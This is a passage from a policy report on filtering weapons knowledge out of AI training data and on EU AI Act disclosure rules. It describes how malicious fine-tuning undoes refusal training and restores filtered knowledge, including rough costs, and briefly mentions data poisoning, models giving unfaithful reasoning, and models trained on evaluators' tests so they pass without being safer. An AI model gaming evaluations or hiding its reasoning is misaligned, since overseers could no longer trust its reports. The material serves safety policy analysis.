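Sampling is also poor protection against sabotage, as it is against data poisoning. Logging all critical development work would suit that problem better, and this plan is still on the roadmap of Anthropic (2026), with a target of 1 January 2027. Adherence to the constitution is one of the roadmap's reasons for the logs, but its list of what AI will search them for includes suspicious insiders and security threats, not the conflicting training data that the Responsible Scaling Policy mentions. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still intend to look for such data. For now, the company is relying on the existing reviews that it says made the new check redundant, and its notice does not describe how those reviews work.

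## Removing weapons knowledge from training data

Asking developers which hazardous text they will remove makes sense only if removing it makes a model less able to help someone build a weapon. Several commitments depend on filtering having this effect. The UK's 2023 guidance and Amazon's framework describe reviews of training data, and the EU's Code of Practice mentions filtering as a possible safeguard. Researchers at Anthropic and the nonprofit EleutherAI published experiments on filtering in August 2025, and studies from 2026 support some of their findings and complicate others.

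### How a filter works

Without a shared list of known passages to match against, a developer has to estimate what each document contains. A typical filter works like this:

1. The developer defines the hazardous topic, usually with help from experts, and collects examples of documents that fall inside and outside it.
2. Software searches every document for keywords that are common in the hazardous examples and rare elsewhere. This is cheap enough to do for the whole dataset.
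3. A classifier, often a small language model, reads the documents that contain the keywords and scores how likely each one is to be hazardous.
4. The developer chooses a cut-off score.
5. Software removes every document that scores above the cut-off.
6. The developer trains a model on the remaining data and tests it on hazardous and harmless subjects. Training a second model on the unfiltered data shows how much difference the filter made.

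Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. A filter with 90% recall removes 9,000 of the hazardous documents and misses the other 1,000. If the filter has a 2% false-positive rate, it also removes 2% of the harmless documents. That is 199,800 documents, or about 22 for every hazardous one removed.

Moving the cut-off reduces one of these errors but increases the other. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

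| Cut-off | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 100 | 999,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 1,000 | 199,800 |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 19,980 |

These counts weight every document equally, but one laboratory manual left in the data could teach a model much more than a thousand news articles that mention a pathogen.

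Searching for keywords before running the classifier saves money but adds another chance to miss hazardous documents. If the keywords catch 95% of these documents and the classifier catches 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%.

Some documents are both hazardous and useful, so no filtering cut-off can exclude all hazardous documents without also excluding useful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, warns that removing all such documents would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

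### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compares six ways of detecting text about CBRN weapons. The simplest matches documents against a list of names, and the most compute-intensive uses a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify each document. The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used language models to write some.

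Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it cost too much to run on an entire pre-training dataset. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous), and a perfect score is 1.

A score of 0.94 can overstate how well a filter would work on a full dataset, because the score depends on how common hazardous documents are in the test set. The filter in the worked example would also score 0.94 if half the test documents were hazardous. In the example's full dataset, where only one document in a thousand is hazardous, it would score 0.08, because nearly everything it flags is harmless. Amazon's scan for abuse images raised so many false alarms for the same reason. However, Chen and colleagues checked samples of the text their filter flagged and found the kind of information they wanted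 to remove, so its precision was probably much better than in the example.

Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents also proved a poor guide when the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's choices. The filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real pre-training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's test scores alone and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

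For the main experiment, the team trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. It tested them on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, where guessing gives a score of 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

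Filtering had a real but small effect of about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. The unfiltered model already scored poorly, so the experiment doesn't test how filtering would affect a model that gets most of the questions right.

It is also unclear why two-thirds of the advantage remained. The filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have worked out answers from harmless science. A better classifier could fix only the first problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the second, as the UK government did in 2023.

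### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested a much blunter filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used relatively harmless facts related to biological weapons as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

A language model extracted keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the same work, the final list had about 6,000 terms, and the team searched more than 400 million documents for them. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of the terms to need further review.

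O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords caught, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They also tried a classifier in a later stage of training, where it labeled nearly half of the documents caught by the keywords as harmless, cutting the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

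A model can score 46% on the standard biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so when measuring the result, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The team also ran a harder version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models trained with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes a chosen subject. Filtering did not noticeably harm performance on subjects other than biology.

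The effect was much larger than in Anthropic's experiment, probably in part because the filter removed so much text on a single subject. The filter also suited the test unusually well, because O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from documents that the creators of WMDP had collected, then tested the models on WMDP questions. A developer's filter could do much worse on a hazard that nobody thought to include in the definition.

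### Putting the knowledge back

Anthropic left the effects of later fine-tuning for future work, but O'Brien and colleagues tested them by training their finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards.

The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The filtered models learned nothing hazardous from it, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This matters because many organisations fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could disable a fragile safeguard by accident.

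O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. But creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and text containing truly dangerous knowledge would probably be harder to put together. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing.

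If that is right, a developer has to guard the text it filters out, because an attacker would need that text for fine-tuning.

Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team gave its models 1,000 questions based on biology papers, each with the abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A model with web search could find such passages itself, so filtering protects much less when a model has web search than when it doesn't.

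O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This argument is most convincing for simple facts that appear on a single page. But a novice may not know what to search for or how to combine the findings of several papers, and a capable model could help with both.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous text in a prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

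A company that controls access to its model could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version that can look up dual-use knowledge in a restricted database, while the public version would lack that knowledge.

### Larger models and more precise filters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) investigated whether filtering keeps working as models grow. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

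Researchers have also filtered individual tokens, not just whole documents. An article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

The largest models tested had 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, a model of this size predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They kept their abilities in unrelated subjects but became slightly worse at biology.

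Filtering had more effect on the larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed abilities but stayed small on the others.

This is encouraging because a safeguard that worked only on small models would be useless for frontier AI. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, is more than twenty times larger than the largest model in either study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can master a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

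When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate by lowering the cut-off, which removes more documents, and training a larger model. Harmless subjects appear in so many documents that a large model can still learn them after the filter has wrongly discarded many. However, a more aggressive filter made models of any given size worse at everything.

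The UK government suggested in 2023 that developers might keep some harmful text to teach models to refuse related requests. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. After identical training in refusing medical questions, models trained on data without medical tokens refused those questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Models trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The choice of filter therefore affects how easily a developer can add other safeguards later.

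The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests almost anywhere in its training data. A promise to filter out "harmful content" may therefore cover some harms that filtering can reduce and others that it can't.

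*DETER* (2026) reports less encouraging results on later fine-tuning. In its largest experiment, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, far fewer than the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because predicting text is different from answering questions correctly, but they suggest that a filter's apparent durability depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

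*DETER* also describes suppression, which adds training steps that make a model less likely to predict text on the unwanted subject. Suppression raised the amount of suitable text an attacker would need roughly twentyfold, to about 2.1 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

Other researchers have looked for ways to keep the benefits of dual-use knowledge. Roland and colleagues add separate modules to a model and direct what it learns about dual-use subjects into them. The developer can remove the modules from the public version and keep them for trusted users. In their tests, this worked almost as well as filtering, without the expense of training several models. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and training the missing content back into a second version for trusted users, which should cost much less than training another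 model from scratch.

Both proposals depend on the developer controlling who uses which version. They would not help a vaccine researcher who relies on a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot publish the full version for only some people.

### Viral sequences in biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model with public weights that was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from across all forms of life.

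The developers left certain viruses out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Some accounts mention only viruses that infect humans, but Nvidia, which helped develop the model, says they excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed viral sequences and agents on official control lists.

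This kind of filtering is simpler than filtering web pages because sequence databases usually record which organism each entry came from. A developer can remove a whole category by its label, without a classifier. Filtering by label can still miss close relatives of the excluded sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues tried a broader filter that also removed non-viral proteins resembling the viral ones.

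The exclusions weakened the models on the missing viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, notes that Evo 2 became worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses.

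Maiwald and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training protein models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and most of the loss came from one family of viruses that the unfiltered model handled especially well. Some other families showed almost no change in certain tests.

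The models also learned little about an excluded virus family from the viruses that remained in the training data. This is evidence that models won't easily reconstruct missing knowledge from related data, though it may not apply to language models, which can read a textbook and reason about it.

Later tests have found that further training on excluded data can restore much of the lost ability, so exclusion alone is not a durable safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

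Leaving viruses out of training data is voluntary, and developers of other models have included them. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model for studying viruses, argues that the model poses little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Such a small share probably limits what the model learns about human viruses, but the experiments with language models show that a small amount of relevant data can sometimes have a large effect.

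### Models that anyone can download

Filtering matters more when a developer releases a model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can block dangerous prompts, check answers, ban users and fix safeguards that fail. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these protections and can often undo refusal training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and the developer can't recall the copies. But if filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of the weights, the model will still lack it until somebody supplies it.

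For a model on a company's own servers, filtering is more of a backup. If a user gets past the classifiers, the model has less hazardous knowledge to reveal. Rathi and Radford also expect that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to reason at length to work out a dangerous answer, which would give the classifiers more text to check.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered the pre-training data for these two models, whose weights are downloadable, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. The model card is more specific than OpenAI's 2023 reply to the UK government, whose examples of filtered material did not include weapons information.

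OpenAI also reduced several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If it dropped documents at random, the measure was crude, because it would have removed useful and hazardous biology in equal proportions, and the model would still learn from the remaining half.

A developer should make these decisions early because retraining a model to fix a problem discovered later is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $8.4 million. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took 80 of the same chips about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $12,000. OpenAI's dataset was probably much larger, so filtering it would have cost more, but still far less than repeating the training run.

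### What developers disclose

OpenAI's description of its gpt-oss filter gives the subject filtered and the stage of training, but not the filter's recall, the share of documents removed or the effect of filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues found this to be typical. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of pre-training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She attributed their secrecy to competition and concern about copyright. These are reasons to hide where the data came from, but not strong reasons to hide a filter's error rate.

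*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for "harmful content" before training a language model, but the categories it names are personal data and sexual material. The developers plan to add detection of individual harms in future. A reader who saw only the term "harmful content" might wrongly assume that the developers had already removed weapons information.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers currently rely more on safeguards added after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. For example, a company can test a classifier on users' prompts in an afternoon and replace it the next day, but to test a data filter properly, it has to train two models, one with the filter and one without.

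The two models can be small, though. A developer could train them on samples of its real data, as Anthropic did with medium-sized models, and publish the difference in their scores and the share of documents removed. This would reveal no hazardous text and very little about the dataset's sources. If filtering continues to have more effect as models grow, the small models would probably understate how much it helps the full-sized one.

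## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Act

The UK guidance, the G7 code and developers' own frameworks let companies decide how much to disclose about their training data, but European Union law gives them less choice. Any company that has placed a new general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that fail to publish one.

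This duty comes from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is separate and voluntary, and Meta has declined to sign it. The Code goes into more detail than the Act about how developers should collect and check data.

### A voluntary code beside a binding law

The Act sets broad duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law. The Code describes practical ways to fulfil them, such as keeping web crawlers from getting around paywalls. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

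A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the Code as adequate for this purpose. However, the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, supervises both signatories and non-signatories.

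Some of the Act's duties apply to every GPAI model and others only to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, a model can qualify as posing systemic risk because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including CBRN incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

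| Duty under the Act | Models covered | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training content | All GPAI models, including open-source ones | Everyone |
| Have a copyright policy | All GPAI models | No one automatically |
| Document the model, including its data | All except free, open-source models without systemic risk | Authorities and companies that build on the model |
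| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office |

None of these duties requires a developer to remove weapons information from its training data. The closest EU provision is in the Code's safety chapter.

### Filtering in the safety chapter

In Measure 5.1, signatories promise to implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. The measure lists eight examples, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". The others include filtering prompts and answers, training the model to refuse requests, and releasing it in stages. Filtering training data is therefore optional, as it is in Amazon's framework, and a signatory can leave it out if its other safeguards are good enough.

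Samwald and colleagues also give a surprising example of data they suggest removing, "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", written records of a model's reasoning that do not reflect how it reached its answer. A model trained on these could learn to give misleading explanations, making it harder to supervise. The measure could also cover text about pathogens, but does not mention it. An introductory passage does encourage developers to find methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

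The standard for judging safeguards may favour filtering training data more than the list of examples does. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Refusal training is easy to undo once anyone can download the weights, whereas data filtering held up much longer in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. A developer of a dangerous open-weight model would therefore struggle to argue that refusal training alone was enough. If the model stays on the company's own servers, filters on prompts and answers could be enough.

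The safety chapter also covers data poisoning, which the UK guidance and the G7 code left out. In Measure 3.1, signatories promise to gather information about each systemic risk using methods "such as" web searches, expert interviews and reviews of training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. They choose which methods suit the risk, so a data review is again optional.

Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release. The strictest rule about training data in this part of the Code forbids signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of those evaluators' tests without their express permission. Doing so could teach a model to pass the tests without making it any safer.

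Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. It must describe the training data at a high level and list every safety mitigation the company has implemented, explaining how each meets the standard and what its limitations are. A company that filters its data therefore has to describe the filter to a regulator, which none of the earlier commitments required. The limitations could include the share of hazardous documents that the filter misses, but the Code does not specify any figures. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation of the finished model, but the Model Report does not have to include samples of training data.

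A signatory that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable cannot proceed until it has reduced them. As in the developers' own frameworks, this rule applies too late to change the model's pre-training data.

### Crawling and copyright

The copyright chapter relies on a 2019 EU directive. The directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the rights holder has opted out, in which case a developer needs permission. The scope of this exception is still uncertain, and a case about it is pending before the Court of Justice.

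artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what signatories promise:

- They have a copyright policy, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it inside the company.
- Their crawlers collect only lawfully accessible content and do not circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers.
- They exclude websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers.
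- Their crawlers obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs.
- They take technical measures to reduce the risk that a model's output infringes copyright, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms.
- They name a contact for rights holders and deal fairly with complaints, apart from groundless or repetitive ones.

These promises are far more specific than the "appropriate safeguards" in the G7 code. A website owner can check server logs to see whether a crawler ignored robots.txt, without access to the training data.

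The promises about crawling cover the collection of web pages, but many developers also download datasets that others have compiled. A company could respect site owners' wishes when it crawls and still acquire a page from an archive whose compiler ignored them. The complaint procedure might help the owner afterwards, if the owner finds out.

Opt-outs are also easier to apply to websites than to individual works. A novelist can block crawlers from her own site, but that doesn't stop them from collecting a pirated copy on someone else's. The Commission has been studying a registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work wherever a developer finds it, similar to hash matching for abuse images.

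According to Fortune (2025), major copyright holders complained in a joint statement in March 2025 that the draft chapter "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers whose work crawlers encounter.

### What regulators and customers can see

Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form for each model before it reaches the EU market. Its data fields cover the sources, types, scope and volume of the data, and how the developer curated them and addressed bias. The developer must update the form and keep it for at least ten years.

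The AI Office and downstream providers (companies that build products on the model) can request the form. The developer should normally answer a downstream provider within 14 days. The Code encourages publication but does not require it, so an author or an independent researcher has no right to see the form.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

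Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

By signing only part of the Code, xAI avoids the specific commitments on crawlers, opt-outs and documentation, and accepts a chapter in which data filtering is optional. The Act still requires both companies to have a copyright policy and to publish summaries of their training data, a duty that does not depend on the Code.

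### The public summary

Developers must publish their summaries using a template that the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends the duty to every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, so it covers data that promises about "pre-training data" alone leave out. The mandatory part of the summary does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

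Developers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. If they train the model on further data, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. If a developer cannot recover some information about an older model without disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gap, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

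The Commission requires different amounts of detail for different sources. The table compares the main fields with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market.

| Subject | What the template requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
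| Public datasets | Names of large ones, and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, and types of other datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | "Other", in all four formats |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | No names; data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
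| Scraped websites | Crawlers, their behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; types of website but no domain names |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Names of the GPAI models that generated it, if they are on the market | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
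| Illegal content | A general description of measures to avoid or remove it | Steps that "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers |

### What a reader learns about GPT-6 Astra

Some of this is useful. Website owners learn the name of OpenAI's crawler and that it is designed to obey robots.txt, so they can block it. OpenAI also says it applies opt-outs to public web datasets where the signals are available, which partly closes the gap for data that others collected. ChatGPT users learn that their conversations may be used for training, depending on their privacy settings.

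An author who wants to know whether OpenAI trained the model on her novel learns almost nothing. OpenAI names Common Crawl but not the releases it used, so she cannot search the relevant pages. She also cannot tell whether OpenAI scraped a particular site, because OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" in the field for domain names.

OpenAI's answer seems to fall short of the field's instructions, which are to list the top 10% of domain names, with "example.com" as the model for an entry, and to provide a downloadable file if convenient. OpenAI could point to a passage in the explanatory notice that describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, from MLex, reported uncertainty about the scope of the requirement soon after the template appeared, so the Commission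 may need to clarify it before it can enforce it convincingly.

Other answers are puzzling. The template offers only "yes" and "no" for licensed data, but OpenAI added "other", saying its partnerships may include access to non-public content. OpenAI also answered that it did not train on users' interactions with "the AI model", but then that it did train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, through which users interact with its models. It may have taken "the AI model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which had few users before its release. OpenAI dates its scraped data from 2013, two years before the company existed, and does not explain who collected the earliest part.

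The ranges are wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and everything larger falls into one category. OpenAI would have ticked the same box whether it used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The rule for public datasets also allows large omissions. A dataset counts as "large" only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If OpenAI used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed.

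The summary contains even less about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI mentions filtering for "quality and safety" but not weapons, although it had named biosecurity filtering in its model card for gpt-oss a year earlier. The template has no field for filtering hazardous knowledge. Its section on removal covers content that is illegal in the EU, such as CSAM and terrorist material, and most papers about pathogens are legal. OpenAI could have described this filtering in one of the optional boxes, but it wrote "N/A" in most of them.

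### Rights holders and trade secrets

Rights holders object that such coarse summaries do not help them enforce their rights. William Fry's *EU Releases AI Training Data Template* (2025) points out that the template does not require developers to identify specific works, so its value for licensing is uncertain. An author who suspects infringement still has to prove that a developer used their book. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners of websites outside the top 10%, on request, whether they scraped the site, but developers can refuse or not reply.

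Open Future, a digital-rights organisation, had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and regretted in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt et al., 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels, which help only if somebody can act on the information, and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

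Developers argue that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The Act requires the Commission to take trade secrets into account, and the Commission accepted much of the developers' argument when it designed the template. Developers do not have to publish the exact mix of their data or how they curated it, since competitors could copy methods that took years to develop. They also have to disclose little about licensed data because, in the Commission's view, the rights holders already know what they agreed to. That is reasonable for a publisher that negotiated a contract, but the authors it publishes may know much less.

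Secrecy is harder to justify for the names of public websites. Their owners can often see crawlers in their server records, and competitors scrape the same web. A list weighted by volume would still reveal a little about which sources a developer values, but the Commission considered trade secrets when it chose to require the top 10%. That compromise already largely favoured developers, and a developer that withholds the names as trade secrets is reopening it.

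### Whether developers publish adequate summaries

For the first year, most large developers published nothing that met the requirement. OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI released major models in the second half of 2025 without meaningful summaries, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), although OpenAI and Google included very brief descriptions of their data in model cards. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* found only four providers that had published summaries, all with small or open-source models.

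Summaries began to appear as the date for fines approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The legal duty had been the same for almost a year, so the prospect of a fine probably explains much of the change.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, has been collecting and grading the summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that it had found 39 by early August 2026. By December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80 and listed another 46 models that appeared to need a summary. The number missing also rose, so the growth does not show that compliance became more complete.

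The list of missing summaries is preliminary, because one document can cover several models. In August the lab had found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol was based on Luna. Readers cannot easily tell whether a model needs its own summary. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

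Each summary receives two grades. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, define transparency as providing clear, structured, accurate and consistent information, and usefulness as allowing people to understand the training process and act where necessary. A selection of the grades from the December list shows how far apart developers are:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
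|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Meta refused to sign the Code and Anthropic signed all of it, but Meta's summary for Muse Spark received the same grades as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5. xAI scored higher than OpenAI for usefulness. Signing the Code evidently does not make a company's summary more informative. This makes sense because the template is the only guidance for writing a summary.

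The high grades for Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative are evidence that developers can complete the template in detail. OpenAI might suffer more commercial harm by doing the same, since a project that builds open models has fewer secrets to protect. Bria AI, which makes image generators, may be the better comparison, and it did much better than the largest developers.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most of those using Common Crawl had not identified the version. Some providers, including Mistral AI, had not named their crawlers, so website owners could not know which to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content. The lab also reported that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing CSAM. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok operates,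 after manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM appeared there. That investigation falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and concerns what users saw on X.

These grades, like the Cambridge scores for the replies to the UK government, measure only what developers disclose, because the lab has no access to the datasets.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and corrective measures from a company, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The fine for breaching the GPAI rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

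Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that ignoring a request for information, or sending a misleading answer, can bring a fine of the same size. Regulators can therefore penalise false claims about secret data. If a developer told the AI Office that it had filtered its dataset but its internal records showed otherwise, the false answer would itself be an offence.

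The AI Office may verify that a developer has completed the template correctly, but it does not plan to examine whether the developer used specific works. Its power to test models is little help in determining this, because a model's abilities are hard to trace to particular documents.

People outside the Commission can alert it to possible violations. Companies that build on a GPAI model have a legal right to complain about its developer, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has opened a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool. An employee who had seen a dataset could use the whistleblower tool to expose a false summary that no outside reviewer could detect. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the enforcement work.

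### The first requests and what followed
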